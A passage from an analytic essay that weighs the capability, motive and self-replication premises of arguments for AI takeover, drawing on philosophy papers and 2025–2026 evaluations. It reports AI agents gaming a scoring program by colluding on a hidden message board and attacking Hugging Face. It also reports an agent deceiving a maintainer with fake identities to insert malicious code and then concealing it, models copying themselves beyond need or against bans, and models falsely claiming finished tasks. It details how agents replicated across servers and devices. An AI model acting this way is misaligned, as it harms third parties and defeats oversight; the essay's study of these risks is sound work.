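The contributions of individual and social learning are hard to separate in evolution. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* reports that species with larger brains tend to do more of both, and that the two seem to use many of the same mental resources. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* treats brains as organs for acquiring and storing useful knowledge from either source. By contrast, *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* questions whether the exchange of information could by itself make up for the considerable disadvantages of large brains and group living. This dispute is about how brains grew, however, and a critic can reject Henrich's account of that while accepting that people are now powerful because of knowledge accumulated over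 generations.

Intelligence still matters on Henrich's view, since chimpanzees also live in groups but have not built cities. According to *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, chimpanzees have general intelligence and differ from humans mainly because it is not aimed at learning the skills that make humans economically productive. If either account is even roughly right, a single brilliant machine cut off from everything else would be in the same position as the stranded explorer.

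### The Neanderthals

In a 2015 talk excerpted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

Chimpanzees are a better example than Neanderthals of superior intelligence bringing dominance. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and among primates a larger brain usually goes with more ability to solve problems. Henrich therefore thinks the newcomers might have been less capable as individuals. DNA suggests that Neanderthals in Europe lived in very small groups, while the newcomers had a larger population and so may have had the better collective brain. Some researchers have also speculated, on limited evidence,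 that the newcomers had bows or other projectile weapons.

According to the genetic findings Patel describes, several kinds of human lived across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago. One group in the Near East, perhaps between 1,000 and 10,000 people, then expanded enormously. Henrich says nobody knows exactly what gave this group its advantage. It also did not completely replace the other humans, because it interbred with Neanderthals, whose DNA survives in people today.

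The Neanderthals' disappearance shows that a large brain did not guarantee survival. It doesn't show that the more intelligent population lost, because brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence and Neanderthals can't be tested. It is also weak evidence about machines, since both populations were human, could have children together and probably wanted the same land and food. Still, there is some reason for concern if Henrich's explanation is correct. A population that was no more intelligent than its rivals, individual for individual, may have replaced them because it was larger and better organised, and machines might have the same advantages over humans.

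### Advantages that machines could share

The cultural objection is therefore weaker against many machines than against one. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and repeated improvement among many AGIs to be important in any move from human-level systems to superintelligence. A human apprentice may need years to learn a trade, and the next apprentice has to start again. Once developers have trained a model, every copy has the same skills from the start. Copies can also read from a shared store of notes, and they don't need to develop separate languages or drift apart as the Dorset did. They also don't need to invent culture from scratch, because developers train language models on huge quantities of human writing.

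Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Derex and Boyd found that partially connected groups were better at producing complex innovations than isolated or fully connected ones, which suggests that a million copies sharing everything might explore fewer ideas than a million different people. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Henrich thinks people underestimate how often useful innovations begin as mistakes, and identical copies may make less varied ones. Developers could make the copies different, but the copies would then coordinate less easily.

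The advantage of speed is also limited. Conscious Entities observes that computers became vastly faster over twenty years while people using word processors still had to wait for them, so faster computation does not translate directly into faster achievement. That comparison is weak evidence about modern AI. A better reason for caution is that some ideas have to be tested in the world, which takes time. A machine could take only a second to think of a new way to prepare cassava, but it would still have to wait to find out whether people who ate it became ill.

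Culture includes physical things as well as information. The Inuit succeeded with both knowledge and equipment, including boats, sleds and dogs, and a modern society's power depends on factories, mines and electricity grids. A machine may know how all of these work without having access to any of them.

### Which abilities give control

If "intelligence" is too general, it is more useful to ask about the abilities people use to gain and keep control. The most important are probably planning, persuasion, research, organisation and physical work. AI is better at some of these than others, and the evidence for each measures something narrower than power.

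When Richards and colleagues described the field in 2023, AI had surpassed human performance at many tasks, but it was easily fooled, stated falsehoods with confidence and sometimes failed to work out cause and effect. As of late 2026, developers have replaced the models of that period several times. Present systems can do more than the 2023 successes suggest, and the faults found then are not a reliable guide to what they still cannot do.

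Machines have been strong planners in closed settings for years. Russell likens proposing to simply switch off a superintelligence to proposing to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Agents such as Voyager plan in the more open world of Minecraft, where a failed attempt does little harm. Failure would matter more in a plan that people were resisting. If the plan had twenty steps and each independently had a 95% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about 36% of the time. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do better, unless a failure alerted the people it was trying to deceive.

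Persuasion would be especially useful to a machine without a body. The fictional AI that Butterick finds most believable is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which can operate the spaceship's systems but has to persuade the astronauts to do anything it can't do itself. Real AI systems already help to manipulate people, though Richards and colleagues observed that they often did so for human scammers. Experiments on persuasion can measure whether someone changes their mind or hands over money after a conversation. Political power requires many people to keep cooperating for months while opponents argue with them, which a short experiment can't measure.

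AI's contributions to research are harder to dismiss as mere test performance. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and others used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Automated laboratories go further by testing AI-selected ideas on real materials. However, someone would still have to make and deliver any weapon the AI designed. Conscious Entities illustrates this gap between design and production with the older example of Hero of Alexandria, who could design a steam engine but lacked the metallurgy to make strong boilers.

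The difference between ability and authority is greatest in organisation. A group of agents might divide up work, share results and supervise one another better than a human office could, but it would control a company's money only if somebody gave it access to the accounts or it broke in. Employers have an obvious reason to give capable agents access, so better performance may lead to more authority. However, a performance test does not measure how much authority a system has already received.

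Robots' physical abilities lag behind software, as the RoboCup teams found. Richards and colleagues expected the gap to persist because developers can copy a program almost instantly and automate much of its improvement, while hardware has to be built.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, can show that one system is more capable than another at those tasks. It usually leaves out opponents who adapt, equipment that breaks and people who refuse to cooperate. A perfect score may mean only that the test has become too easy. But a low score doesn't guarantee safety, because people can give great power to a very simple machine. The doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Richards and colleagues mention, needs only a set of conditions stored on tape and a connection to the bombs.

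## Why machines might act against human interests

A machine might be capable of taking control yet never try to, so the motive premise requires a reason to think it would try.

### Intelligence without a motive

The orthogonality thesis is the usual argument that intelligence supplies no motive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for any goal. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

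An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and therefore do it. Bostrom replies that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand moral facts. He can accept that such facts exist, and even that they move anyone who fully understands them. His thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely. Developers who train a machine to win at chess are presumably more likely to get one with that goal than one with the goal of counting grains of sand.

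The thesis also does not imply that intelligent machines would be hostile. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that intelligence can exist without it. On this view, people compete for rank because their ancestors did, and an engineered machine has no such ancestors. Bostrom accepts much of this. He would expect an alien to care about food, injury and offspring because it would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Leaving aside whether selection might also come to act on machines, he and they disagree about whether a machine without the urge to dominate could still behave as if it had one.

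### Means that suit almost any end

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines could act against human interests. According to Bostrom, Omohundro thought that all advanced AI systems were likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom agrees with the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want.

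Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these would help with very different final goals. The machine that calculates pi, for example, has a reason to stay on, because it will calculate no more digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would probably calculate fewer digits with a different one, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom adds that such a machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats. People might be among those threats, and the matter in their bodies is certainly a resource.

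Bostrom allows for exceptions. A program that can copy itself need not care which copy survives. An agent might even change its final goals so that others will trust it enough to deal with it. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. It would then have a reason to keep a bargain even when it no longer needed the other party.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "this would be useful" to "the machine will probably pursue it". The philosopher Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026) similarly says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even an agent that seeks power may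 want only a little of it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires machines to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

### A case with four endings

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that gaining power helps achieve most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A small example shows how they work.

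Imagine a machine that can end up in any one of four states and will stay there for good. In one of them it is off. The other three are rooms A, B and C. The machine can reach all four at no cost, cares only about the reward it gets in its final state, and always chooses the best plan. We know nothing about its rewards, so we draw a number for each state independently and from the same continuous range, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Each state then has a one in four chance of getting the highest number. The machine will let itself be shut down only if shutdown has the highest, so the probability that it avoids shutdown is

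1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If each of *n* end states is equally likely to best satisfy a machine's goal, and only one of them is shutdown, the probability that a different one is best is 1 − 1/*n*, or 99% when there are a hundred. The machine would therefore usually avoid shutdown even though no one told it to value survival.

Turner and colleagues count the possible ways to assign rewards, so they don't need to draw the rewards at random. Any four different numbers, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, which is three in four again. In their theorems, "most" reward functions means most in a count of this kind. The general version also allows rewards along the way and lets the machine give less weight to later ones. Thorstad explains that if one action opens up everything that another does,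 apart from a change of labels, the first is the best choice in at least as many of the orders as the second, provided that no other action leads to the same places.

In *Pac-Man*, a more familiar example, the policies that earn the highest long-run average reward tend to avoid immediate death, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's own score (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

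None of this shows that the machine would harm anyone, since a machine that wanted to stay switched on might do so by making itself useful. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies would also tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad points out that they give little argument for this.

### What the count leaves out

Training makes a machine far more likely to have some goals than others, just as upbringing does for a person's values. Thorstad imagines that he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who loves robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most of the possible rankings put a crime first, but he is still no more likely to commit one.

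The three-in-four figure is therefore not an estimate for any real system. Good training might make the true figure much lower, but it could be higher if developers reward a machine for finishing tasks that it can't finish while it is off.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar deal with trained systems more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider goals compatible with the machine's training, then put the machine in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Suppose that shutdown is the best choice under one of these goals. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the machine could keep returning to creates a second goal. Under this goal, shutdown is no longer the best choice if the machine gives enough weight to the future. Both goals are compatible with the training, because it never covered the new situation.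 This argument improves on drawing goals at random, but it doesn't show which of the two goals training is more likely to produce.

The count also depends on how we divide the endings. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a place a machine can never leave but where it can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep. If we replace shutdown in the small case with 97 of these harmless endings, there are 100 endings in total, and the best plan leads to Dreamland 97 times in 100. If that would really happen, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the view that a clever machine would notice that the 97 endings are much alike and value them alike. In that case, we can't learn much about what a machine will do by counting endings, and that applies to the original four as well.

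The small case assumes a perfect planner as well as random rewards. Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists this among the gaps in the argument for catastrophe. She agrees that an agent which always maximises some fixed measure of value would tend to want control of nearly everything. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could in principle both be satisfied with red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make them. However, real systems can't do the necessary calculations, so they only approximate such an agent, and Grace thinks some may be far from it. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each room. It would do this reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as taking control of the street to keep mud out.

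Grace is unsure whether businesses would generally prefer the more single-minded kind of system. A system that never looks for a new route is easier to trust, but it fails when something unexpected happens, such as a child standing in the hallway, and customers will pay for one that can handle such events.

She also compares machines with corporations, which seek power and pursue goals that differ from most people's, but which people have so far kept more or less under control. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a corporation consists of human beings who can refuse to do something objectionable or tell a newspaper about it, while copies of a program might do neither.

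### How far random goals take the argument

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have randomly chosen desires, and finds that even this gives very little basis for predicting what it would do. In a single choice between any two actions, such a machine is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions the chances can differ, but in an example he gives they are only 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of *n* actions has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of being chosen, or 25% when there are three. These results assume that the machine may care about anything at all, including how it spends its time, so one that loves calculating pi might not want to stop in order to conquer the world.

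Gallow does find that rationality makes some choices more likely. Such a machine would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to prefer actions that give it more choices later. The case with four endings shows the last of these tendencies. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. If the machine is very disruptive, its survival might even leave more to chance than its destruction would. The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the case for preserving desires too, arguing that a rational agent need not keep its goals.

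Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it and might accept some risk to get it. Survival is usually such an option, because a machine that is still running can choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened without it.

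But most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option confers more power. Tarsney proves this in general, and an example with four outcomes illustrates it. Suppose the first option lets a machine rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A machine that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 does better with the first option, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. A machine that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 does better with the second, which has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which option a machine would take therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

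This matters less when a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything would serve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis would then predict behaviour better, unless the machine already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to seek that power. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, the thesis might have rather little predictive value. Its support for the motive premise therefore depends partly on the capability premise.

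Even an agent that seeks power for itself doesn't have to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals, and he says it is unclear how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he adds that if the first superintelligence had a 50% chance of seeking power, that would be quite enough to worry about.

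### Conflict without a taste for power

A machine might harm people without having any general tendency to seek power, for example by learning the wrong goal. Developers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head, saw no dry tomatoes and stopped watering. Another system had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick. It stood the red brick on end, then let it fall.

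An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and learned to seek the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, because nothing in its training had required it to distinguish the two goals.

Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes. His examples come from simple systems, and language models are much better at understanding what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model wouldn't misunderstand the request as an older program might. But it is weak evidence of how a model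 would act, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question and wasn't under the kind of pressure an agent faces after failing a task twenty times.

People can also tell a machine to do harm that a human clerk or soldier might refuse to do. Bostrom observes that if designers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent machine will pursue it more resourcefully. This applies whether the goal is a doctor's or a scammer's. Better methods for making machines do what their designers intend would fix the agent that collects keys, but they would also make machines more dependable for scammers.

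A machine can act against some people's interests by following instructions that are neither criminal nor unkind. Tarsney describes the alignment problem as roughly that of making sure artificial agents "want what we want them to want", but people want different things. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to set rents as high as tenants will bear. The tenants object, but the agent carries on because it works for the landlord. It has learned the intended goal and nobody has broken the law, yet it still acts against the tenants' interests. Another agent, working for the tenants, might oppose it. Obedience of this kind can satisfy the motive premise without setting all machines against all people.

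### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence about motive comes from two cases in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked real targets while taking hacking tests. The larger case began at OpenAI, which was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate, and within days a large group was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

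OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

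Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and they looked for a general way to pass anyway. Within hours they could produce the required answer to any of the tasks without solving it, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so submitting those answers would have worked. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer operated, rather than to steal the answers.

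On that reading, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, a pass mark, by extreme means. They gathered information and recruited help, which are some of the behaviours that instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. One agent directed work by hundreds of others. But these were steps towards the pass mark, and METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake or planned how to use it afterwards.

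Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which seems odd if each cared only about its own score. But some of them already believed they faced disqualification, so they may have had little to lose.

The agents' behaviour also suggests that understanding the rules may not be enough to make them comply. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. However, a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

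This evidence is limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They studied only agents that had used the message board, and the others may have behaved well or may never have found the board. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, though METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions.

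Transcripts can show what an agent did more easily than why it was inclined to do it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the same models in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough study, they could remove parts of the data and see how the behaviour changes. That might reveal whether the agents had learned in training that this sort of cheating is rewarded.

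### The British test runs

The other case involved fewer agents but was more personal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents in ten of those runs took on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

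Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, but this shouldn't be taken as its normal rate of misconduct, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

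In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

AISI thinks the agent did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's intended limits, which may have encouraged it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. None of them tried to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems, which an agent seeking power more generally might have done.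 But one left accounts and materials behind for other agents, which later agents found and used.

As in the OpenAI case, the evidence fits persistent pursuit of a narrow task better than a wish for power. It still directly supports part of the motive premise, because the agent looked for a way around a person's objection. AISI isn't sure whether the agent knew that the person was real. If it thought the exchange was simulated, the episode is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive human beings. But the volunteer was real, and would have been just as badly off if the trick had worked, whatever the agent believed.

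## Whether AI software can copy itself without people

An agent that looks for ways around people's objections would be harder to stop if it could also copy itself, because switching off one copy would leave the others running. A self-reproducing program would have to do much more than copy a file, so computers' routine file copying doesn't show that software already satisfies the reproduction premise.

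### Four stages of replication

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training and store in a large file. An agent also needs a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets the model use tools and keep track of a task. When people report that an agent has replicated itself, they may mean any of four things:

1. Copying: it has copied these files.
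2. Starting: it has got the copy to run and respond.
3. Obtaining hardware: it has bought, rented or stolen the use of a computer that can run the copy.
4. Persisting: the copy keeps running when people try to remove it.

Copying is easy and achieves little by itself. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication from level 0 to level 5, and at level 0 an agent only has to copy its code within its current folder. Eight models took 40 tests in total and passed 26. The hardest tasks were placing a copy in a neighbouring compartment of the same test system and making a program restart on a schedule. The tests did not cover buying computing power, so an agent could pass all of them using only computers that people had given it.

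AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) covers all four stages. It has 20 families of tasks, containing 86 individual tasks by one AISI count and 65 by another. AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the best five. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. The measure is generous, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>).

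The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they all failed a simple version of a bank's identity check. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would last. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so the scores may understate what they could do. A model that lacks one of these abilities probably can't replicate in the real world. Because AISI tested each ability separately, a model that has them all might still fail to combine them.

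### Palisade's chain of copies

A year later, the American group Palisade Research tested several of these abilities together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to break into a second computer, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Opus 4.6 refused four times, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its rate to about 72%.

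The two Claude models copied another company's model, not themselves. Outsiders can't download Claude's weights, so the researchers gave the agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an "open-weight" model that anyone can download. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore measures how much better Claude became at installing that model on a computer it had broken into. Only Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 19% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%.

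Qwen3.6-27B also produced the longest chain of copies. After one instruction from the researchers, an agent on a computer in Canada copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy still worked.

Air and colleagues accept the obvious criticism that they made the targets easy to attack. They planted a single simple flaw in each target, left login details where an intruder would find them, and installed none of the monitoring and defensive software that a real network would have. They also told the agents where to find the targets and gave each target the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that large models run on. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding computers with suitable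 GPUs that an agent could both reach and break into. The experiment shows that AI software can copy itself and start the copies, but the researchers provided the hardware and nobody tried to remove the copies.

Air and colleagues argue that defenders could still be too slow. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company needs ten days to detect an intruder. But this intruder would be unusually easy to notice, because it has to move an enormous file and then keep expensive processors busy. This activity would look normal only at companies that run large models themselves.

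The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents going rogue. A criminal could supply the motive while the software did the copying. Software might therefore satisfy much of the reproduction premise before any machine has a motive of its own, as the motive premise requires.

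*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw alongside one or three programs without any, and the agent received only the server's address. The models succeeded in taking control of a server in 10.7% to 69.3% of attempts. This is good evidence that agents can find a weak point among sound programs, which Palisade's simpler targets did not test. Fudan researchers had published replication tests before, but this study isn't evidence of replication because no model had to copy itself.

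In earlier work, from 2024, Fudan researchers claimed that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an online critique, the researchers ran few trials of a rather trivial task, which took about 30 steps and did not involve breaking into any system. The critique still accepts that the agents made working copies.

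### Copies that nobody requested

Palisade's agents copied models because the researchers had told them to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for copying that nobody had requested. They put 21 models in charge of an online service and ran ten trials per model in each of two situations. In one, demand rose and the service slowed down. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down running copies of it.

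The instructions never mentioned replication, but starting more copies was a sensible way to do the job. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded how often an agent made more copies than it needed, and report that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency to do so. When demand rose, Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. Under the threat of shutdown, Claude made too many in nine trials and Qwen in none. The tendency seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a single test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

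The agents reached Claude and other companies' models over the internet, so the new copies of the service can't have contained those models' weights. Making these copies was much like what a human administrator does when adding servers for a busy website.

Some further trials tested whether agents would obey a ban on using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without the ban, but in only two with it. When the instructions added that failure would lead to its being shut down, it made copies in three. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. The number of trials with too many copies also rose from none to two, but differences this small could easily be chance. A more striking result in their table is that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials despite the ban, although they write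 that the Claude models complied perfectly.

Other evidence on whether models copy anything unprompted is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research at Berkeley in which models sometimes secretly saved another model's weights to a different server, though no prompt had mentioned protecting it. It also reports that Google DeepMind found earlier examples of models scheming to avoid shutdown were largely caused by how their prompts were worded. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, though the ability it measured had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

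*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed have conflicting results. It covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models that did best in Palisade's test.

### What limits the number of copies

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that crossed four countries, has 27 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they fill

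27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 gigabytes.

At one gigabit a second, sending the 54-gigabyte file would take about seven minutes. Palisade's chain averaged 54 minutes per copy, so the transfer would be a small part of that time.

Running the copy is much more demanding. Palisade ran this model on a single A100, a GPU whose 80 gigabytes of memory can hold one set of the weights but not two. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become a million in 20 hours, and each would need its own GPU. Air and colleagues estimate that renting an A100 costs one to two dollars an hour, so a million of them would cost $24 million to $48 million a day. Agents might cover their rent by doing useful work, but then their number would depend on how much customers were willing to pay. They could avoid rent by using stolen computing power, but few computers that an intruder can reach over the internet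 have suitable GPUs.

The hardware may become less scarce if capable models shrink enough to run on household devices. Anthropic studied this possibility in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the company's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes.

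In a separate test, the much larger GLM-5.2 spread Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, to all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The devices had no password protection, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. It was far too big to run on the devices, and the models that would fit on them could not manage the whole process reliably. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026), Anthropic thinks small models could match GLM-5.2's results in this simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

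Even then, copies would have to multiply faster than people removed them. Anthropic estimates that such a program would need one to two days to reach each new host, according to Nairametrics. Mirai, an earlier program that took over household devices, is a precedent for removal. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

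If infections disappear at a constant rate, a 92% drop in 14 days means the average infection lasts about five and a half days. A program small enough for one device could spread to roughly three to five others in that time, so its numbers would grow until it ran out of vulnerable devices. A model divided among 15 boxes is much more fragile because each box holds a different part of it. At the same removal rate, it would lose a box about every nine hours and would need spares to keep running. Whether AI software could keep running and spreading therefore depends heavily on the size of the smallest capable model, though these calculations are only an illustration because they apply one kind of program's clean-up rate to another.

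Copying a program doesn't create more chips or power plants, so the size of a software population depends on how many processors its members can rent or steal and how long they can keep them.

### Whether a million copies are a million individuals

If a million copies of one model were running, we would need to know what makes a machine the same individual over time to say how many individuals there were. A comment on *Personality self-replicators*, an online essay, distinguishes the weights, the character, the conversation and the scaffold. An agent could copy its instructions and memories to a new computer while still relying on a company's hosted model to do its thinking. It would not have to steal the weights, which is difficult, and it could later switch to another company's model while keeping its memories.

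Palisade's Claude agents left behind a Qwen model with a copy of their task but without Claude's weights or history, which is closer to appointing a successor than to reproducing.

Botanists have a similar problem counting plants that spread from fragments, such as Japanese knotweed. Depending on what they want to know, they can count the stems or treat everything that grew from one original plant as a single individual. The sensible way to count machines also depends on the question.

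Each running copy counts separately when measuring how much hardware or electricity the copies use, or how much work they can do at once. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a million of them is much closer to one opinion than to a million independent opinions.

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently. In Palisade's tests, the same Qwen model refused the task in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78% against the third. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, which probably explains some of the variation, but copies in the real world would also receive different instructions and could accumulate different experience. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* mentions a test in which copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and the success rate rose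 from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Shared weights also don't give copies a shared interest, since a landlord's agent and the tenants' agent opposing it could be copies of the same model. The Berkeley models, however, protected a model other than themselves. For the purposes of displacement, a million copies would be a million workers with the same training. We would have to know what each was trying to do to tell whether they were also on the same side.

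## Whether machines could build more machines without people

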